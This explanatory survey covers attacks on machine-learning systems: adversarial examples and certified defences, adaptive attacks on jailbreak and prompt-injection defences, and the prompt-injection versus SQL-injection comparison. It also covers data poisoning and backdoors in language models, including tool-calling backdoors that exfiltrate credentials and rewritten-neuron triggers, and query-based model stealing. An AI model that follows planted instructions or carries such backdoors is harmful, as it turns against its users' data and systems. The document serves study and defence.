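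In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric reason for that gap. They began with images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, while real pictures of one class varied in only 10 or 20. If the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog lies close to it, and an attacker needs to change the picture only slightly to have it classified as a cat.

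Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions for "cat" and other classes. Even in the most robust networks, these regions had far more dimensions than the set of real pictures. The method probably overestimates the number of dimensions, because every image started as fresh noise, which varies in every direction. Still, a network that classified cats as people do would not have assigned high confidence to any of these images. Hardening seems to have removed only part of a very large region of wrongly classified images.

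### A guarantee within a small radius

Salvatore and colleagues note that robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound, because an untried attack may be stronger. Randomised smoothing uses a proof instead of searching for attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the best-known version in 2019.

The owner starts with any classifier and adds random noise to every number in the input. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The classifier labels many noisy copies of the same input, and the system returns the most common label. Call the probability of that label pA, and the probability of the runner-up pB. No change to the input can then alter the system's answer if its length is less than

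R = (s/2)(q(pA) − q(pB)).

Here q is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, q(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the formula gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because the noise is much larger than the attack. If the attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r/s standard deviations, and most of it still overlaps the original cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is perpendicular to the direction of the attack. The top label then still keeps at least the probability that corresponds to q(pA) − r/s, and the runner-up gets at most the one that corresponds to q(pB) + r/s. In the example, an attack of length 0.3 leaves the top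 label with at least 75%. The two labels can become equally likely only when the attack reaches length 0.64.

This guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it covers only changes of length up to 0.64, which is small. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a length of 1.73 and is already outside the guarantee. If the attacker spreads the changes evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, the guarantee covers about 3 steps per number on the scale of 255, compared with the 8 that RobustBench allows. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, it covers less than half a step. Stickers on road signs and printed glasses cause changes far larger than any such guarantee covers.

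The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a confidently wrong answer gets one too. The owner has to estimate pA by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. If 100 copies all get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% sure only that pA exceeds 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the limit rises to 1.6, so a hundred times the computation roughly doubles the radius. More noise would also enlarge the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it obscures the picture and causes the classifier to make more mistakes.

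### Attackers who know the defence

Most defences have no proof that they work, and published test results have been a poor guide to how well they do. CERT/CC warns that cleaning up inputs before classification, or hiding the gradient from the attacker, fails once the attacker knows about the defence. At the end of 2020, RobustBench listed four published defences with which models classified between 0.00% and 1.35% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack.

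Tests of a defence are convincing only if they include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers working on language models had largely forgotten this lesson. Developers were testing new defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's restrictions, or prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads.

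Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 such defences, ranging from carefully worded instructions to retrained models. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored the results and used the scores to produce better candidates. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two defences that emphasise the user's real request let through as little as 1% of attacks from a fixed list but more than 95% of attacks adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defences based on wording alone.

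The study gave the attacker plenty of computing and used whichever attack seemed most likely to succeed. This is the right way to test whether a defence has removed a flaw, and none of the 12 had. It is a weaker test of whether a defence is worth having, because the study did not try to measure how much effort each attack took. A defence that makes an attack take a day instead of a minute may still discourage many attackers. An owner can reasonably use such a defence as a mitigation, provided the rest of the system does not depend on it.

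### Prompt injection and the lack of separate instructions

Prompt injection resembles an older attack that programmers have learned to prevent. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds each command by pasting in a visitor's text, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value.

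In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads security professionals. In his example, a recruiter asks a language model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to ignore the model's other instructions and approve him. The model receives the request and the CV as one sequence of tokens, the words and parts of words that it processes, and predicts what comes next. It has no equivalent of the database's separate channel for values. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

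Developers can still mark which part of the text is data, and train the model to ignore any instructions in that part. Both techniques make attacks harder. But while a database program always enforces the separation between instructions and data, a marker in a language model's input is only more input, and its influence depends on the weights. An attacker can look for wording that outweighs the marker, just as the spammer looked for words that outweighed "prize". Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined relied on training models to ignore instructions in data.

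David C's argument is about how current models work, and the test results so far support it. Neither proves that separation is impossible. He writes only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be properly solved, and someone might still build a language model that enforces the separation.

People have known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and before most of those sites were protected. He fears that companies are now building language models into their products in the same way. *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, an article on the news site The Record, reports that attackers have already used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming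 assistant.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

If the model cannot be trusted to ignore an attacker, its owner can still limit the damage. David C recommends treating the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The owner should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker who plants text in the model's input can do anything the model's tools allow.

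If an assistant can read a user's email, search the user's files and send messages, a stranger could email it an instruction to find a contract and send it back. Filtering out suspicious phrases is a weak defence, because the attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways. A stronger defence is an ordinary program around the model that disables file search and sending whenever the model's input includes an outsider's email. The model may still follow the instruction, but its request for the file fails. The program applies the same rule every time and contains no learned function that an attacker could fool.

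The general principle, which David C takes from a discussion on social media, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. He also cites two design papers from 2025, one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which set out architectures for different situations. Logging refused requests can also reveal an attacker before he succeeds, because he usually needs several attempts to get the wording right.

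These designs reduce what the system can do. People want email assistants because they can read a message and act on it, and a strict version of the rule forbids this. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule on privileges acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Owners will be tempted to grant exceptions, and each exception restores some of the attacker's access.

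The designs also do not help when the wrong answer is itself the harm. The recruiter's model can do damage without any tools, simply by giving a bad candidate a high score. In that case the owner needs a second source of information, such as a person who reads the CVs of the highest-scoring candidates. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

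The owner of an image classifier can also change what reaches the model. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two widely used programs for detecting people. A site could require everyone to wear a uniform, which rules out the T-shirt whatever its pattern. It could also switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images. This replaces the model, but the protection comes mainly from the camera, because a heat pattern is much harder to produce than a printed one.

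### What retraining can repair

Retraining is the closest thing a model's owner has to a patch, and sometimes it is enough to repair a particular failure. The owner can then send out new weights much as it would send out new code. In 2019 Apple dealt with a vulnerability in Face ID, which unlocks its phones, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple published no details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new models changed or what else might have fooled them.

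Retraining works much less well against attacks that were not part of it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested small language models trained to detect spam against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens that change the model's classification. Adversarial training against GCG reduced the attack's success rate to 10% or less in all 16 runs, and ordinary accuracy stayed within two points of its starting value. When the models were trained against a weaker attack instead, GCG's success rate did not fall that low for any of them, at any size. A developer who retrains a model against the wrong attack can therefore still leave it open to a better one.

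The gaps can also depend on the kind of change made to the input. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that adversarial training of already trained image classifiers made them more robust to changes in a picture's structure but not to changes in its colours. More data and larger models also helped, but slowly. Ten times as much data reduced the success of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%.

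A software patch that checks the length of a text before copying it stops every overlong text, including ones no attacker has written yet. Retraining a model lowers the success rate of the attacks the developer thought of, and of other attacks to the extent that they are similar. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer has to find examples of it, retrain the model and test again for lost accuracy. If an attacker has planted examples in the training data, retraining on the same data can put the attacker's changes back into the new model.

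## How does an attacker corrupt a model before it is used?

A training program treats every example in its data as evidence of what the model should do. Anyone who can add examples can therefore change the weights without breaking into the machine that stores them. Choosing the examples well is a problem with two levels:

choose P to maximise A(w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises the average of L(w, x, y) over D and P together.

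D is the honest training data, P is the poison, and A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. The owner solves the inner problem by training the model as usual. The attacker has to solve the outer problem, which in principle means training a whole model to test each candidate P. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found a shortcut for support vector machines in 2012. They calculated how the finished classifier would change as one poisoned example moved, then moved the example in the direction that did the most damage. This method is impractical for the full training of a large language model, so attackers usually write examples that show the behaviour they want and rely on the model to learn it during training.

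### Wrong labels and correct labels

In label flipping, the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. Suppose a naive Bayes spam filter learns from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. It sets each word's weight to the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. "Prize" occurs in 200 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, so its weight is ln(0.2/0.01) = 3.0. A spammer with many accounts then reports 50 of his own "prize" messages as legitimate. The word now occurs in 150 of the 950 messages labelled spam and 60 of the 1,050 labelled legitimate, and its weight falls to 1.0. He needed to change only 2.5% of the labels because "prize" was rare in legitimate mail.

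In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 5 of the 1,000 spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a weight of −3.0. The spammer sends 20 messages that are obviously spam but contain the word "meeting", and honest users report them as spam. The weight rises to −1.4, so the word is now much weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. One message has room for thousands of words, so the same 20 messages can weaken all the ordinary words at once. Nelson and colleagues used this method to make a filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

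The same idea works on pictures. An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog very slightly so that a network's internal signals for it nearly match those for a particular photograph of a cat. A person checking the altered picture still sees a dog and labels it "dog". Training then adjusts the network to label that pattern of signals "dog", so it gives the cat photograph the same label. This works best if the attacker knows which network the victim will build on. Poisoning can also help an attacker learn about the training data. Wang and Luan cite work in which it made membership inference considerably easier.

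If an attacker ruins a spam filter, its owner will soon hear complaints. A backdoor is harder to notice because the owner does not know which trigger to test.

### A backdoor from planted document to output

Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple backdoor in language models that they trained from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain string of characters, the trigger, appeared. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.

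A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Its loss is −ln p, as in the spam filter, but here p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the ordinary part of a poisoned document, ordinary predictions keep the loss low. After the trigger the tokens are random, so the model minimizes its average loss by giving every token in the vocabulary the same tiny probability. Because the ordinary part varies in length, only the trigger reliably marks where the gibberish begins, and each gradient step on such a document strengthens the link between the trigger and this uniform prediction.

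Once the model is in use, an attacker can put the trigger in a prompt or in a document that the model will read. The model then gives every possible next token about the same probability, so the program that chooses tokens from its predictions picks them more or less at random. The user gets nonsense, while users whose inputs don't contain the trigger get normal answers.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), planting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack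 did not work with 100.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models are normally trained on more text, so the attacker would need more documents to reach the same percentage. The table shows the difference, assuming the study's usual 20 training tokens per parameter and its average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

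| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Placing 155,000 documents in someone else's training data would be hard, but one person could publish 250 web pages in a day. The developer of a larger model also collects text from more places, which gives the attacker more places to plant documents. The extra clean text does not dilute the effect of the poisoned documents. A likely reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken what the model has learned about it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

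Souly's group found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch raised the number needed. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned examples.

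This does not prove that 250 web pages could corrupt a finished chatbot, because the study's poisoned models did not go through the further training that developers use to make a raw language model helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues say earlier evidence is inconclusive on whether backdoors survive that training. In one experiment, backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters and the attacker controlled 0.1% of the initial training data. In another, larger models kept their backdoors more often, but the researchers had planted them after the initial training.

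### Harmful behaviours and larger models

Gibberish is also a fairly mild harm, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. The better evidence for worse behaviour comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Souly's group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models still refused. The team got similar results when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

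Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took about an hour and cost less than $100. The article also reports that larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones, which agrees with earlier fine-tuning research that Souly and colleagues cite.

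Ten examples are far fewer than 250, but they are harder to place. Anyone can publish a web page, but fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, so an attacker would have to place someone among them or tamper with their work in some other way. Researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning the web. The experiment also did not test models as large as the biggest commercial ones, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat while the training data grew more than twentyfold, so it probably does not jump just beyond the sizes tested, but the largest models remain untested.

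### Buying a place in the training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get his examples into a dataset. They looked at ten image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses with labels or captions. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses. Each user has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

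Researchers calculated that an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of the pictures in each image collection they studied, or about 40,000 in LAION-400M. To see whether people still downloaded these collections, they bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, returning only an error message. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

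The $60 buys control of some pictures but does not guarantee a successful attack, because the attacker cannot change the captions and so needs pictures whose captions already suit him. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the team replaced 1,000 suitable pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. Attacks intended to get a harmless picture classified as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

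Attacking Wikipedia takes a different method, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which the English Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a given page. A malicious edit made just beforehand stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later. By one of their estimates, an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. If a few hundred documents are enough to corrupt a model, the attacker would need to alter only a tiny part of that text.

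### Backdoors in downloaded weights

An attacker who distributes a finished model can tamper with it directly, without corrupting anyone else's training data. Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and other people publish modified versions. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These are copies modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Their weights differ from the originals by design, so a change in the weights is not suspicious in itself.

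In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated a backdoor that such a copy could contain, described in slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and a public collection of 113,000 conversations in which a model uses software tools. They trained the model to react to the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot" by calling a tool with a web address they controlled. They then ran it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for letting a model work on code. When the phrase appeared, the model fetched a script from that address, and the script uploaded passwords and login keys from the user's working folder. The model behaved normally on other requests. The backdoor cost less than $50 and took up about 43 million trainable parameters, or 0.6% of the model's size.

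*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same danger from poisoned datasets and partly trained models. As with prompt injection, the harm depends on which tools the model can use. A coding agent, for example, can run commands with whatever permissions its user has given it.

An attacker can also restrict the change to a small part of the model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a version of a Qwen coding model in which only the first layer differs from the original. The altered layer passes on the user's request almost unchanged, but it treats the operator's instructions as if they included an order to add a backdoor to the code.

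The Lazarus technique, which Microsoft published in November 2026, corrupts a model without training it. Many neurons, the small units that each add one signal to a model's computation, are almost never active. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, rewrote the weights of a few such neurons so that they respond to a trigger and force the model to produce a particular token. Several such tokens in a row can form a command. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test in which he changed ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model and asked it to repair a server. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, the model issued a command to download and run a script.

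### Checking where the data came from

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against expired domains. The compiler of a list publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, for every picture, and the download program discards any picture whose fingerprint no longer matches. Six of the ten collections adopted this after the team told their maintainers about the attack. The check reliably blocks swapped pictures, but it also rejects harmless changes, such as a website saving its pictures in a smaller size. When the researchers downloaded LAION-400M again, a strict check would have discarded about 183 million pictures, close to half the collection, because they had changed since its release. The researchers saw no sign of malice in the changed pictures they examined.

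For Wikipedia, they suggested collecting the articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time to check them. Neither defence helps if the data was already poisoned when the compiler first collected it; a fingerprint, for example, shows only that a file has not changed since then.

Developers can also filter the text itself. A filter could easily find documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, but a programming example with a subtle security flaw looks much like the flawed examples that honest people publish. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model to give a response that never appears in the training data, so searching the data for that response would not reveal the attack.

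### Searching for the trigger

The owner of a finished model can scan it for signs of a backdoor. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and tries each as a trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random, and approximate versions of it often activate the backdoor too. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs, so the owner does not need to know what the backdoor does.

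Microsoft says that the scanner rarely raises false alarms. It needs the model's files, so customers of closed commercial models cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It would probably also work poorly against Lazarus, because a model with rewritten neurons was not trained on poisoned examples and so cannot reproduce them.

Comparing a model's weights with the original is more useful for detecting rewritten neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while an implanted neuron usually means large changes in a few places. Papailiopoulos reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look, but he warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Comparing weights also requires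 a trustworthy original. It would probably not expose a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's, because training spreads that change over millions of weights, much as ordinary fine-tuning does.

Behavioural tests can also miss an attack triggered by the computer a model runs on, as the security company CertiK showed in *Weight2Shell* (2026). Different chips round numbers and order additions slightly differently, so the same weights can give results that differ in the last digits. CertiK taught a model to request a tool, then trained part of the network to suppress that request on an NVIDIA chip. With identical weights on an Apple computer, the model ran a command. An auditor who had tested it only on NVIDIA hardware would have found nothing, so CertiK advises testing a model on the machines that will run it.

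### Removing a backdoor

An owner who suspects a backdoor but cannot find the trigger might train the model further on clean data. In Souly's language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned data, though every arrangement had worked almost perfectly at first. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites an Anthropic result in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Safety training mostly corrects how the model responds to the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and there is no bad behaviour to correct.

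Unlearning is meant to remove a particular behaviour or the effect of particular examples from a model. If the owner knows which documents were poisoned, the cleanest method is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights, for instance by training the model to give normal answers when the trigger is present. Both approaches require the owner to know the poisoned documents or the trigger, which a careful attacker hides.

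Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. A vector derived from six general questions, which an earlier Anthropic study had used to detect backdoors, worked no better than random vectors. A vector derived from the trigger itself worked better, but a real user would not have had the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so an owner could wrongly think a repair is harmless.

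### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors will evade every practical scanner, including those not yet built. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The dishonest company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. For any application, the key lets the company calculate a small change that reverses the decision. It could then sell approvals by telling customers how to change the last digits of the amount they request.

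The first construction uses digital signatures, which let software check who issued a file. The company adds a component that tests whether certain minor digits of the application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the component reverses the decision. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could send applications for years without finding one on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Even if the bank saw some doctored applications, it could not make another. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add this backdoor to any model, and how to make it survive further training by gradient descent. An auditor who reads the model's code or weights might still notice the extra component.

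The second construction also defeats an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple models in which the first layer is made of random numbers and only what comes after it is trained. The company follows the prescribed training procedure exactly but draws those random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To find the pattern, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

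Both results rest on assumptions of this kind. The first requires that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, which much of internet security already depends on. The second requires either that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve or that a hidden pattern in noisy data is hard to find. Most experts believe that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. The second result also covers only two simple families of models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

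It also matters to defenders that the attacker in the proof carries out the training. Someone who only plants documents on the web has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably leave traces. Some searches for backdoors may therefore still succeed, but the proof means that a clean scan cannot make up for distrust of the company that trained the model.

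Two methods could limit the damage without finding the backdoor. The company that trains the model could prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that it did not choose alone. This takes much more computation than the training, and it doesn't help a customer who also relies on the company to design the procedure. The customer could instead add random noise to every input, as in randomised smoothing, which may stop the small change from activating the backdoor. The customer then has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the change larger.

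### Poisoning outside research

Attackers have tried label flipping. Elie Bursztein, who then led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter, and that they had made at least four large attempts within a few months. Users may also have corrupted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, but some of the messages only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so it is unclear how much the model had learned from users.

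There is much less evidence of hidden backdoors in real attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two of their collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one case in the first collection, a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in the second. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Criminals do put harmful models on Hugging Face, but in one well-documented case the harm came from an ordinary malicious script packaged with a copied model description (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). Researchers built the BadSeek, ProjectDiscovery and Lazarus backdoors as demonstrations.

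The lack of confirmed cases is some reassurance, but less than it would be for most other attacks. A company hit by ransomware knows within hours, because the attacker has to contact it to get paid. The victim of a backdoor may never see the trigger, and if a coding agent runs a harmful command because of a backdoor, investigators could easily blame a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake by the model.

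## What can an attacker copy by sending a model queries?

Even if an owner guards a model's weights well, customers still need to be able to query the model. Each answer depends on the weights, so it reveals something about them. For a simple model, a few answers are enough to work out all the weights.

### Solving for the weights

Take a logistic model like the spam filter, but with only two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its weights are 2 and −1, and its starting value, or offset, is 0.5. It computes the score s = 0.5 + 2x₁ − x₂ and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s). An attacker who knows the form of the model but none of the three numbers can undo the last step, because the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal s. He needs three queries:

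| Input | Answer | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | Offset: 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | First weight: 2.498 − 0.498 = 2.000 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | Second weight: −0.498 − 0.498 = −0.996 |

The small errors come from rounding the answers to three decimal places. A model with d inputs has d weights and one offset, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) used this method to copy models hosted on commercial services such as Amazon's.

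Even if the service hides the probability and returns only a verdict, an attacker can copy the model's behaviour by finding points where the verdict changes. With x₂ held at 0, it changes at x₁ = −0.25, and with x₁ held at 0, it changes at x₂ = 0.5. He finds each point by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie, and ten queries narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width. The score is zero at both points, so the first weight must be 4 times the offset and the second −2 times the offset. He cannot learn the offset itself, but a model with weights of 4 and −2 and an offset of 1 gives the same verdict as the original on every input.

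### The last layer of a language model

A large language model has billions of weights, and its answers depend on most of them in a complicated, nonlinear way. In 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the last layer is an exception, because it is linear. Before choosing each token, the model computes a list of h internal numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, W, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, while h was about 2,000 in one of the models they attacked.

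The 50,000 scores therefore cannot vary freely. In a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and h = 2, each answer is a list of five scores, and every such list is a mixture of the same two lists, the columns of W. Once the attacker has seen two independent answers, he can write any later one as a mixture of them. With a real model, he collects answers until each new one is a mixture of those he already has. The number of independent answers is then h. He can also recover W from them, though possibly with its columns mixed together. He cannot detect the mixing because the earlier layers could compensate for it.

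The services gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let customers raise the score of any token. The team raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until those tokens appeared among the most likely, then read their probabilities and corrected for the amount added. For less than $20, the team recovered the last layers of Ada and Babbage, two small OpenAI models, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost less than $2,000. After the team warned OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack did not recover the other layers, and no comparable method is publicly known for recovering them from a model of that size.

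### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker who cannot solve for the weights can still train a model of his own on the target's answers. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make small models out of their own large ones. They call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. For a classifier, the student's loss on one input is

−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to class i and pᵢ is the probability that the student gives it. The loss is smallest when the two agree. Suppose the teacher gives a picture 70% for "dog", 25% for "wolf" and 5% for "cat". The bare label "dog" would tell the student only which class came first. The probabilities also show that the picture looks more like a wolf than a cat, so the student learns more from each query.

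Chatbots usually return text without probabilities, so the attacker treats each token of the answer as the correct next token and trains the student with the ordinary loss, −ln p. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes several such projects. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query.

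An attacker can collect other useful outputs besides answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers set up to work on safety, describes several in *Adversarial Distillation*. An attacker can ask the target model to criticise a piece of reasoning, or to grade another model's answers and explain the grades. The grades can then be used in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The attacker can also train a third model to tell the target's answers from those of the student, the model being trained to imitate the target, and then train the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart.

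The student may have a different design from the teacher and will usually learn only some of its abilities. How much it learns depends partly on how many answers the attacker can get and how much computing power the attacker has. The student doesn't automatically acquire the teacher's restrictions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on harmless programming answers could pick up skills that also work for cyberattacks, without the safeguards that would have blocked that use of the teacher. The student's developer could add safeguards, so this danger depends on who does the copying.

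### What counts as a successful copy

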